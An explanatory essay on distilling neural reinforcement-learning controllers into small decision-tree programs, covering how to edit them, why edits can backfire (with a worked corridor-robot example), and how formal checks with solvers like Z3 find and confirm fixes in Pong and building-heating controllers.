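# Editing learned controllers after they have been distilled into readable code

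## How a trained network becomes a program that can be edited

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a short program for playing the video game Pong. An if-statement in the program tested the height of the opponent's paddle, although a player has to hit the ball. The researchers replaced that variable with the height of the ball, and the program played as well as before.

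An algorithm wrote the program by fitting a decision tree to the choices of a neural network that had learned Pong by trial and error. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. They do it because, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) points out, a network keeps its behaviour in thousands to millions of numbers that interact in complex ways. When such a network does something unwanted in a game, a robot or a vehicle, nobody can look up the number to change. The usual remedy is retraining, or further learning from data or reward. With a distilled program, someone can instead read the code, find the line responsible and rewrite it.

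### The basic terms, with Pong as the example

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the learning system controls one of them. A *state* describes the game at one moment, here as a list of numbers for the positions of the ball and the paddles. An *action* is what the system can do next: move the paddle up, move it down, or leave it still. The *reward* is the number the game returns, +1 when the system scores and −1 when its opponent does. A *policy*, or *controller*, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network until its policy collects a lot of reward. The finished network is called the *oracle* when it serves as the model for a copy.

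Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The *value* V(s) is the total reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards, usually with later rewards counted a little less. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the same total when the next action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Suppose the ball is about to pass the paddle and only moving up will reach it. Moving up might have a Q-value of 0.50, while the other two actions lose the point and have a Q-value of −0.90. With the ball at the far end of the court, the three Q-values might be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, since there is plenty of time to correct a bad move. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

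The copy is usually a decision tree. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) gives the standard definition of a tree policy, in which each inner node holds a yes-or-no test on the state and each end point, or *leaf*, holds an action. To choose an action, the controller starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that matches each test's result until it reaches a leaf. The *region* of a leaf is the set of states that lead to it.

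### Why recordings of the oracle are not enough

The obvious way to copy a network, called behaviour cloning, is to let it play, record each state with the action it chose, and fit a tree to the pairs. This often fails because the copy's own actions decide which states it meets next, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the network visits. One wrong action can take it to a state the network never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, and it may then err at every remaining step. A run of T steps has T chances for a first error, and each can lead to errors on up to T steps, so the extra penalty can reach T²ε. It would be about Tε if errors did not lead to more errors. For 1,000 steps, one error in 10,000 and a penalty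 of at most 1 per step, the two figures are 100 and 0.1. The larger is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, they trained a controller to imitate a human's steering on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planning algorithm that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up pressed against the obstacle and stayed stuck there, because its training data did not include that situation.

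Their answer was DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works as follows:

1. Let the oracle play, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the copy play and record the states that it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Look up what the oracle would have done in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new copy to all the data so far, and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best.

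With this procedure, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. Mario got about 3,000 units into stages that average 4,200 to 4,300 units, much farther than with cloning.

DAgger guarantees that the learner's performance falls short of the oracle's by at most about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce performance if the oracle takes over straight afterwards. The quadratic growth disappears if the oracle can recover from most mistakes, because u is then small, but it returns if one mistake loses the game, because u is then of order T. ε now stands for the error of the best policy *of the permitted kind* on the states collected, and for a tree of 16 nodes it may be large however many rounds one runs.

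Experiments also favour DAgger. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 small policies (trees, linear formulas and tiny networks). Cloning did worse than DAgger on simple control problems and simulated robots.

### Giving weight to the states that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a small example of how this misleads. An agent walks along a row of states. The oracle walks left and, at one particular state, steps down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always walks left agrees with the oracle everywhere along the way except at that state and earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but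 finds a reward only slightly below T at the other end. A learner that counts disagreements will therefore choose the policy that always walks left.

Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

Both V and Q refer to the oracle. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action in that state. In the Pong illustration above, it is 0.50 − (−0.90) = 1.40 when the ball is about to pass the paddle and 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01 when the ball is far away. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before each fit it resamples the data so that states appear in proportion to their weight. The urgent state therefore appears 140 times as often as the harmless one. VIPER then fits a tree with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 that repeatedly picks the single test that best separates the actions. Both VIPER and DAgger seem to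 work with trees, but their mathematical guarantees do not apply because they require a convex loss, which trees do not have.

Bastani and colleagues reported that VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 on Atari Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Later work has not found this advantage in small trees. INTERPRETER, the method that Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and used for the Pong program, performs equally well with and without the weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares the two procedures on control tasks and small grid worlds and also finds no gain for trees of readable size. Part of the disagreement may come from the Q-values, since the weights help only as far as they reflect how much a mistake reduces future reward. The oracle behind VIPER's Atari result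 was a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values directly. Kohler and colleagues trained their Atari oracles with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which produces action probabilities but no Q-values, so they used the logarithm of the probability instead, a substitute that Bastani and colleagues had suggested. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's scores for the two highest-scoring actions, and notes that the result is not a literal reproduction of VIPER.

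In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) object that VIPER weights states by importance but treats all the wrong actions in a state as equally wrong. They instead score each action by its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), and build the tree to maximise that score. They also prefer to train on the oracle's own recordings, because DAgger adds states that the oracle might never meet, and these still shape the tree. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to read the tree, because some branches may exist only to handle the mistakes of earlier copies. The advantage score works on its own only when the tree is large, so for small trees Li and colleagues had to add a penalty for any disagreement with the oracle.

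For programs that people are meant to edit, then, the DAgger loop looks like the part worth keeping, and the weights look optional.

### From tree to code, and the kinds of edit

Turning the fitted tree into code involves no learning. INTERPRETER writes each test as an if-else statement and each leaf as a return statement, then merges redundant branches. Unlike VIPER's trees, its trees can compare the difference between two inputs with a threshold, as in `Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59`. A network's boundaries between actions are often slanted, and a tree that tests one input at a time needs many tests to approximate a slanted boundary. On the Atari games, trees without these difference tests did not come close to the oracle, even when they were large.

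Here is half of the Pong program, with its tests rearranged to save space (it chooses the same actions as the original):

```
if Ball.x > 0.05:
    if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.43 or Ball.x - Ball.y <= -0.20: return "NOOP"
    else: return "RIGHT"
elif Enemy.y > 0.25: return "RIGHT"
else: return "LEFT"
```

The variables are rescaled horizontal (x) and vertical (y) positions. In Atari Pong the joystick actions LEFT and RIGHT move the paddle down and up, and NOOP leaves it where it is. The other half has three more tests and covers the states where `Player.y - Ball.y` is at most −0.59.

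An *edit* is a direct change to a program like this one. The table lists the main kinds. Kohler and colleagues made only the variable swap in this program; the other rows are illustrations.

| Kind of edit | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| Move a threshold | `Ball.x > 0.05` becomes `Ball.x > 0.20` |
| Swap a variable | `Enemy.y > 0.25` becomes `Ball.y > 0.25` |
| Change a leaf's action | `"NOOP"` becomes `"LEFT"` |
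| Add a guard | a new line at the very top, `if Ball.x <= -0.90: return "NOOP"` |
| Split the task | one test at the top chooses between two complete programs |

Moving a threshold shifts the border between regions, while changing a leaf's action affects everything inside one region without moving its borders. A *guard* is a rule placed at the start of a program that overrides the rest whenever the rule's condition holds. It is the easiest edit to write because its author does not have to understand the lines below it. Kohler and colleagues added one to a program for the submarine game Seaquest, and Bastani and colleagues added one to a tree for a simplified Pong. Splitting the task helps when no single small program can do all of it. For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues distilled one program for play above the net and another for play below it, and wrote a line that picks between them.

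### What editing requires

This works only if the inputs mean something to a person. The Pong program can read `Ball.y` because separate software, OCAtari, extracts the positions of objects from the game's memory. A tree over raw pixels would have the same structure, but a reader would learn almost nothing from a test on the brightness of one pixel. The Mario controller of Ross and colleagues, which was not a tree, took in 27,152 yes-or-no features, too many to work with easily even if they had all been named. INTERPRETER drops inputs that never change during play, which cuts the list for Seaquest from 172 to 54.

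The choice of inputs also limits which edits are possible. If the inputs for Seaquest leave out the oxygen gauge, an editor cannot add a rule about the oxygen level without first adding the gauge to the inputs.

The program also has to be small. A program is *transparent* if a person can follow every step from the state to the action. Every decision tree over meaningful inputs is transparent, whatever its size. A program is *readable* if a person can also take in the whole of it. VIPER's trees range from 3 nodes for balancing a pole on a cart, through 769 for Atari Pong, to 9,757 for a simulated running robot. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and 769 nodes is compact for that purpose, but a person would have to read 385 leaves. INTERPRETER's programs have 16 to 64 nodes, so at most about 32 leaves.

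Large trees are still common where formal checking is the goal. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 tests and 1,801 leaves per agent when the depth is limited to 15 tests. A person can follow one decision through such a tree in minutes but can't realistically read the whole tree.

In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues estimated the effort of tracing a program's decision by the time the program needs to compute one action, and the effort of reading it through by its length in bytes. Trees computed actions faster than small neural networks but were sometimes longer, because a tree stores many branches that any single decision skips. Computation time matters more when an editor has a recording of the controller doing the wrong thing, because the editor can trace that state to its leaf,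 even in a big tree. Length matters more when the editor wants to find unwanted behaviour before it happens, because that requires reading the whole program.

There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues that even a tree with five splits has to be read path by path, and that a short formula is easier to parse. That argument rests on one example from a preliminary experiment, and earlier user studies cited by Kohler and colleagues found trees easier to understand than equations. Another approach is to fit a tree and then prune it, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026).

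Finally, the copy has to behave enough like the oracle to be worth editing. One way to measure this is *fidelity*, the share of test states in which the two choose the same action. The example of the agent in the row of states shows why fidelity is not sufficient: a copy can agree with the oracle nearly everywhere and earn nothing. Most researchers therefore also compare the reward. On simple control problems, small copies almost always match their oracles. Elsewhere the record is mixed:

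- With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two, although by its authors' own account no program of up to 64 nodes matched the oracle on Tennis before they split the task.
- Among simulated robots, it matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper.
- In the larger 2025 comparison, the small policies on average fell short of their oracles on both simulated robots and Atari games.

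Topin and colleagues warn that a distilled tree can be arbitrarily worse than its network, and needlessly large because it reproduces useless quirks of the network. Their method avoids copying by changing the learning problem so that any policy the network learns is exactly a tree. Demirović and colleagues use no network and search the possible trees directly. The number of candidates grows very fast (with 100 possible tests and two actions, a tree with three tests can take about 16 million forms), so they skip trees that would provably behave the same as one already tried. Both methods produce programs that people could edit in the ways described above, but they work best where a small tree can solve the task.

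### An edit changes the copy, not the network

Neither distillation nor editing the program changes the oracle network. Edits affect the robot only if the program replaces the network as its controller, so it is important that the distilled program performs well.

The program is also an unreliable guide to what is wrong with the network, because its errors can come from either the network or the copying. In Seaquest, both the network and the program failed to bring rescued divers to the surface, since the game gave no reward for it. In simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a situation in which their 31-node tree lost the ball, a problem the original network did not have.

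It is harder to tell whether the Pong network itself relied on the opponent's position. The program's test on `Enemy.y` could reflect a *shortcut*, a learned dependence on a feature that merely goes along with the right one during training. But the test could also have come from the tree-fitting algorithm. In ordinary play, the opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated, so the algorithm could probably reproduce the network's choices about equally well with either variable. Replacing the variable corrects the program in either case, but it leaves the network unchanged, so distilling the network again may well produce a program with the old test.

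## What one edit does to a controller's behaviour

An edit to a tree program changes the action in every state of the region it touches, including states the editor never considered. It also changes which states the controller reaches afterwards, because the next state depends on the action. An editor can work out which states have a new action by reading the program. The later effects are much harder to predict because they depend on the rest of the program and on the environment.

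### One new action for a whole region

Some edits affect far more states than others. In the Pong program above, moving the threshold in `Ball.x > 0.05` to 0.20 affects only the states where `Ball.x` is between 0.05 and 0.20. Those states now go to the test on `Enemy.y`. A guard, by contrast, can affect parts of many regions at once.

People usually make an edit because they saw one mistake, but the same leaf also handles states in which the old action was fine. Suppose a controller passes through a region 20 times in a run. The new action gains 2 points in the one state where the old action failed and costs 0.2 points in each of the other 19. The edit corrects the mistake and still loses 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 points per run. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

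*Kintsugi* (2026), a paper on repairing the rules of an agent that does simulated household tasks, describes an agent that carried an object to the right container but failed to put it away because the container was closed. A rule to open every container would have solved that problem, but it would have wasted steps or produced invalid actions at places that do not open. Under the accepted repair, the agent opens the container only if it can be opened and is closed. The equivalent edit to a decision tree is to add a test that splits the leaf, so that the new action applies to only part of the old region.

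### The performance-difference identity

There is an exact formula for the total effect of an edit. It uses the *return*, which is the reward from a whole run with later rewards counted less: the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount. It also uses the advantage from the previous section, here measured against the old policy:

A_old(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s)

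This is the gain or loss from taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy. It is zero for the action that the old policy would have taken anyway. The formula, known as the performance-difference identity, is:

return of new policy − return of old policy = average of [ A_old(s₀, a₀) + γ A_old(s₁, a₁) + γ² A_old(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on are the states and actions in a run of the *new* policy, and the average is over many such runs. The advantages are still those of the old policy.

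The proof starts with Q_old(s₀, a₀), which on average equals the first reward plus γ V_old(s₁). Subtracting V_old(s₀) gives the first advantage. The second term of the sum contains −γ V_old(s₁), which cancels the γ V_old(s₁) in the first, and the same happens at each later step. This leaves the new policy's discounted reward minus V_old(s₀), which is the difference between the two returns.

Researchers usually credit the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard's work from 1960. The version above uses unscaled values, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* does, whereas Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ. Bastani and colleagues prove a version for undiscounted runs of fixed length, with the oracle as the old policy and the tree as the new one.

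The example of the agent in a row of states illustrates the identity. When the agent always walks right, nearly all of its disagreements with the oracle have an advantage of zero, because the oracle could still turn round and collect the full reward in time. Only the last step loses any reward. When the agent always walks left, its single mistake has an advantage of −T.

Most terms in the sum are zero for an edited program, because it behaves as before outside the edited region. The total effect therefore depends only on how many times and how early the program visits that region, and on how much the new action gains or loses at each visit.

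### Two edits to a robot's route

Consider a robot that starts at a place S. It can take a corridor, which ends the run with a reward of 10 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. It can also go to a place D on a detour. The program has two rules:

```
if place == "S": return "take corridor"    # edit 1: "go to D"
if place == "D": return "go back to S"     # edit 2: "go to goal"
```

The discount is 0.9, and moving between S and D earns nothing. The original program has a return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. It never reaches D, so nobody has tested the rule for D.

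Edit 1 sends the robot from S to D to avoid the risky corridor, but the old rule at D sends it back to S. The robot goes back and forth forever, so its return falls from 8 to 0. Under the old policy, going to D once would only delay the corridor by two steps, so that choice is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48 and its advantage is 6.48 − 8 = −1.52. That is the loss from one detour, but the edited robot repeats the detour every time it is at S, at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. The discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.3, which makes the total loss 1.52/0.19 = 8.

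Edit 2 makes the robot go from D to the goal, where it gets a reward of 10 and the run ends. By itself, this edit doesn't change runs from S, because the robot still takes the corridor and never reaches D.

With both edits, the robot goes to D and then to the goal. The reward of 10 comes one step later than it would from the corridor, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The identity gives the same answer. Under the old policy D was worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so going to the goal from there has an advantage of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. The change in return is −1.52 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 1.

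| Program | At S | At D | Return from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | corridor | back to S | 8 |
| Edit 1 only | go to D | back to S | 0 |
| Edit 2 only | corridor | go to goal | 8 |
| Both edits | go to D | go to goal | 9 |

### Why a sensible edit can do harm

Edit 1 looks right to a person because a person would continue from D to the goal. The program does something else at D, and the advantage depends on what the program does. Computed repairs for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, have also caused this kind of cycling.

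The harm can also be nearly invisible in a single decision. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, going to D has an advantage of only −0.16, because a two-step delay hardly matters. But the robot still loops forever, and the loss is still 8.

An edit cannot lower the return if the new action has an advantage of zero or more in every state of the region, because every term in the identity's sum is then zero or more. But the editor seldom knows the exact advantages, and small errors in them can add up over a run. Kakade and Langford cite a bound for a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the policy's value can drop by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε for a discount γ of 0.9.

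### How edits depend on one another

Edit 1 alone lowers the return by 8 and edit 2 alone leaves it unchanged, but together they raise it by 1. Someone who tested each edit separately and kept only those that raised the return would reject both.

The order of the edits also matters. Once edit 2 is in place, D is worth 10, so going there from S is worth 9 and has an advantage of +1, which makes edit 1 an improvement. Making edit 2 first never lowers the return, while making edit 1 first produces an intermediate program worth 0. This suggests correcting what happens later in a run before redirecting the controller towards it.

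Edits to later steps may show no benefit at first. Kakade and Langford describe a similar problem in learning, where improvements in states that the current policy seldom visits hardly change the return from the usual starting states, even if a much better policy would need them. Their remedy is to start some runs from a wider range of states. For the robot, edit 2 raises the return from D from 7.2 to 10, so a run that starts at D shows the benefit immediately.

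Sometimes a failure can't be fixed by editing what the controller does at the point of failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. The correction has to come earlier, when the car still has time to slow down. The paper's controllers divide the possible states into boxes and store one action for each box, much as a tree stores one for each leaf, so two repairs that each work alone can need different actions in the same box. Each repair also changes which states the controller can reach, so the repair algorithm has to repeat its safety check from the earliest affected step.

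Correcting failures one at a time may therefore never finish. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the general procedure of searching for failures, removing them, and searching again. If the search is a complete formal check and the procedure stops, the result is safe, but the procedure is not guaranteed to stop in general.

### Why old recordings are a poor test

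Checking what the edited program would do in states recorded from the old one can reveal unwanted actions in parts of the region that the editor overlooked. But the recordings, like those of the oracle in behaviour cloning, don't include states that only the edited program reaches.

In the robot example, the old recordings contain one visit to S and none to D. Adding up the advantages over these recordings gives −1.52 both for edit 1 alone and for the two edits together. The true changes are −8 and +1, so the estimate greatly understates the drop from edit 1 and has the wrong sign for the two edits together.

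Old recordings give a better estimate of the loss when the change is small. Suppose the robot, with edit 1 only, randomly chose the detour on one in ten visits to S and the corridor otherwise. The loss would be 0.17, close to the estimate of 0.15 from the recordings. If it chose the detour half the time, the loss would be 1.28 against an estimate of 0.76. Kakade and Langford's learning algorithm makes use of this by blending in only a little of the new policy at each round, whereas an edit to a program normally replaces the action outright. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on training methods, points out that performance can also fall during learning when a new policy spends more time in a state where it had no training. The robot has the same problem at D, where its rule is untested.

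*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) compared several ways of editing a table of hotel prices in a simulator to bring it closer to a fixed benchmark rule. One measure compared the edited table's prices with the benchmark's in the states that the *benchmark* visited, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of prices) to 2 (no overlap). A table produced by a search procedure scored 0.328 but earned only 98.91 per available room when it ran on its own, against 108.75 for the benchmark. A table from another editing method scored much worse, at 1.197, but earned 108.47.

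The difference in states may not explain the whole gap. The measure compares the mix of prices within 12 broad groups of states, so a table can have the right mix and still put the wrong price in a particular state. Either way, only running the edited tables revealed the loss of revenue, so an editor should run the whole edited program from its usual starting states after every edit.

### What no edit can do

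If two states have the same values for every input, the program has to treat them alike, however cleverly someone rewrites the code.

Suppose the corridor is blocked one time in ten, and the robot's only input is its location. No edit can make its route depend on whether the corridor is blocked, so the best possible return is 9, from always taking the detour. With a sensor at S that detects the blockage, a program could take the corridor when it is clear and go through D to the goal when it is blocked. Its return would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9, which is 0.9 more than any program could achieve without the new input.

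When a leaf is right in some states and wrong in others, it helps to check whether those states have different inputs before trying to fix it. If the inputs differ, an editor can add a test to separate the states. If the inputs are identical, the editor can add an input (which may be a memory of earlier readings), accept the best compromise, or change an earlier action so that the controller avoids the ambiguous situation.

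### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is that the reward may be the wrong measure. The identity shows how an edit changes the return, which is useful only if a higher return means better behaviour. In the robot example, suppose the −10 stands for hitting a person and should have been −100. The original program is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Edit 1 alone, which leaves the robot going back and forth forever, now improves the return by 1, because a robot that achieves nothing is better than one that hits people.

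Rewards in real tasks can also leave out behaviour that matters, as the Seaquest reward leaves out surfacing. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, and both the network and the decision tree distilled from it got the maximum reward. Neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling towards the upright position, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. Zhu and Chang note that hotel operators may want prices to stay predictable and close to an approved rule, which a check of revenue alone would miss.

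The return is also an average, and the original robot's return of 8 combines runs worth 10 with runs worth −10. A safety requirement may rule out the −10 runs whatever the average is. Edit 1 alone prevents all of those failures, but the robot then never reaches its destination.

Finally, the corridor example is simple enough to calculate exactly, but real controllers have too many states for that. Editors have to estimate the return from a limited number of runs, which can easily miss rare failures. Even if 1,000 runs show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Kresse and colleagues had a car controller that behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but their formal analysis found a possible violation after three steps. They could not tell whether it was a rare failure the runs had missed or a false alarm from an overly conservative analysis.

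## Using formal checks to find and correct faulty rules

Test runs can miss rare failures, so researchers also use *verification*, an attempt to prove that a controller meets its *specification* in every state the proof covers. The specification is a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. When the proof attempt fails, the editor often gets a *counterexample*, a specific state or run in which the controller breaks the specification.

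### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

A short list of inequalities describes the region of each leaf exactly. In the half of the Pong program shown earlier, the final `return "LEFT"` applies when `Player.y - Ball.y > -0.59`, `Ball.x <= 0.05` and `Enemy.y <= 0.25`. To check that the program never chooses LEFT when `Ball.x` is above 0.50, a computer adds `Ball.x > 0.50` to the list for each LEFT leaf and looks for a state that satisfies the whole list. No such state exists for this leaf, since `Ball.x` can't be both at most 0.05 and above 0.50. Each check is quick, and there is at most one per leaf.

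Neural networks are harder to check than trees. In a common design, each artificial neuron either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, and each combination of these two behaviors across the network gives a different formula for the output. The network that Bastani and colleagues trained for a simplified Pong had 600 neurons, which could allow up to 2^600 combinations, while their tree for the same game has 16 leaves. Exact checking of networks is NP-hard, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many current tools therefore compute outer bounds on the network's output for a whole set of inputs, and split the set into smaller ones if the bounds are too loose to show whether the network passes the check.

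Bastani and colleagues timed robustness checks on decision trees and a neural network for Atari Pong. *Robustness* is how far the inputs can shift from a given state before the action changes. For a tree, this is the distance to the nearest region with a different action. Checking their 769-node tree took just under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, then a leading tool for checking networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it measured the distance less precisely. Larger trees take longer to check, and the 7,967-node tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Tools for networks have improved since 2018, so the gap may now be smaller.

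A check for robustness, or for a rule such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead", covers one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues call such checks step-wise and note that they need no model of the environment. But step-wise checks cannot show that a whole run is safe, because a series of individually acceptable decisions can still end in a collision.

To check a whole run, the solver needs a model of how the environment responds and usually a separate copy of the controller for every time step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) identifies these repeated copies of the network as a reason such problems can become intractable. For 40 steps of the simplified Pong, the copies of the network would contain 24,000 neurons in total, while the copies of the tree would contain only 600 tests.

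### Proving that a Pong program never loses

The simplified game has one player. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. No solver can check infinitely many steps one by one, so they proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the field, it will be back in the upper half within 40 steps. A lost ball never comes back, so the tree cannot lose during those steps. When the ball returns, the same claim applies again, which extends the proof to a game of any length. They assumed that the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so 40 steps give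 it time to cross the field twice.

The check works as follows:

1. Divide all states into pieces so that, within each piece, the tree chooses one action and the ball either flies freely or bounces in one particular way. The next state is then a linear function of the current one.
2. For each of the 40 steps, require the new state to follow from the previous state by the formula for its piece.
3. Add the condition that the ball starts in the upper half and the condition that it does *not* return in time.
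4. Give all of this to Z3, a program that determines whether any numbers can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If Z3 finds such numbers, they describe a game that breaks the claim. If it shows that none exist, the claim holds for every starting state.

The formula printed for the requirement in step 2 appears to contain a slip. A peer reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues noticed that the formula joins its pieces with "or", which would make it true whatever the ball did. The slip probably didn't affect the results, because with that formula the ball could jump anywhere, and Z3 would always have found a violation instead of a proof.

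The tree had survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, but Z3 took under 5 seconds to find a way for it to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the field, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues studied this counterexample by hand and found two ways to remove it. One was to add a guard at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in a region where the tree had taken a clearly poor one. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units, which was enough by itself. After each change, they reran the check and proved that the controller never loses.

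Lengthening the paddle may be sensible, but it changes the game and leaves the faulty rule in the policy. Another reviewer asked why this was better than changing the policy, and whether further counterexamples might exist. The published paper addresses both points with the guard and the repeated proofs.

The guard shows how a person and a solver can share the work. The solver found a failure that had not appeared in 50 games, a person worked out what was wrong and wrote the new rule, and the solver checked the result. This second check covers every state that the edited program can reach from the permitted starts, so it avoids the weakness of testing an edit on old recordings. Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair for future work.

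### Checking a heating controller leaf by leaf

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, automated the edit as well as the check. Their controller chooses the *setpoint* of a heating and cooling system, the temperature the system aims for. Its inputs are the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present.

The oracle combined a learned model of the building's temperature with a random search for good setpoints. In ten simulations of the same day, the search chose setpoints from 15 °C to 22 °C, and its choices for the same time of day were often quite different. An and colleagues therefore ran the search many times for each situation in a sample, kept the setpoint it chose most often, and fitted a tree to these choices.

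They wrote three criteria for the tree, using a winter comfort range of 20 °C to 23.5 °C:

- When the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the current temperature.
- When the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the current temperature.
- When the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

The rules for cold and warm rooms specify only the direction of the correction. An and colleagues did not require maximum heating or cooling, because that could push the temperature past the other end of the range before the next decision 15 minutes later.

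A program checks these two rules one leaf at a time. It follows the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, combines the tests along the way into a range for each input, and compares the leaf's setpoint with the rule for that temperature range. Suppose a leaf covers rooms between 17 °C and 19 °C and has a setpoint of 18 °C. This leaf breaks the rule for cold rooms, because a room at 18.5 °C would get no heating. The program replaces the setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, which is 21.75 °C here, or presumably 21 °C or 22 °C in practice, since the system accepts only whole degrees.

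For comfortable rooms, An and colleagues sampled likely situations and used the learned temperature model to estimate how often the room would stay comfortable. They reported these results for two cities:

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected because the room was too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected because the room was too cold | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

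The corrections in Tucson affected about 5% of the leaves. An and colleagues then tested the trees in a simulated building with five zones, over one January. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, while an earlier learned controller had saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The headline figure, a 68.4% increase in energy saved, is roughly the average of a 15% increase in Pittsburgh and a 121% increase in Tucson.

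### Gaps in the heating guarantee

An and colleagues say the rules for cold and warm rooms give a 100% guarantee on the controller's behaviour. The algorithm printed in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* does not quite guarantee this, because it checks a leaf only if the leaf's entire temperature range is outside the comfort range. For example, a leaf might cover rooms between 19 °C and 21 °C and have a setpoint of 18 °C. A room at 19.5 °C would be too cold and get no heating, but the algorithm would skip the leaf because part of its range is comfortable.

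The accompanying text can be read as describing a check for any overlap, which would catch this leaf, and the researchers' code may run that check. If the code follows the printed algorithm instead, the 88 corrections are a minimum, and even Pittsburgh's tree may contain faulty leaves.

The gap is easy to close. Any setpoint inside the comfort range is above every temperature that is too cold and below every temperature that is too warm. A single guard would therefore satisfy both rules in every state, without checking any leaves:

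```
if room_temp < 20 or room_temp > 23.5: return 22
```

However, this guard would also override leaves that already satisfy the rules, perhaps with better setpoints than the guard's. Checking each leaf separately lets an editor change only the ones that fail. If a leaf covers temperatures on both sides of the 20 °C limit, the editor could split it there and correct only the cold part.

A more serious problem is that the printed check tests only temperature, not occupancy, although An and colleagues meant the criteria for occupied hours. When the building is empty, the reward behind the oracle's decisions counts only energy use, so a good policy would let empty rooms get cold. The check would flag such a rule as faulty, and the correction would turn the heating up. The paper doesn't report how many of the 88 corrected leaves were for empty rooms, so some may have been sensible ways to save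 energy.

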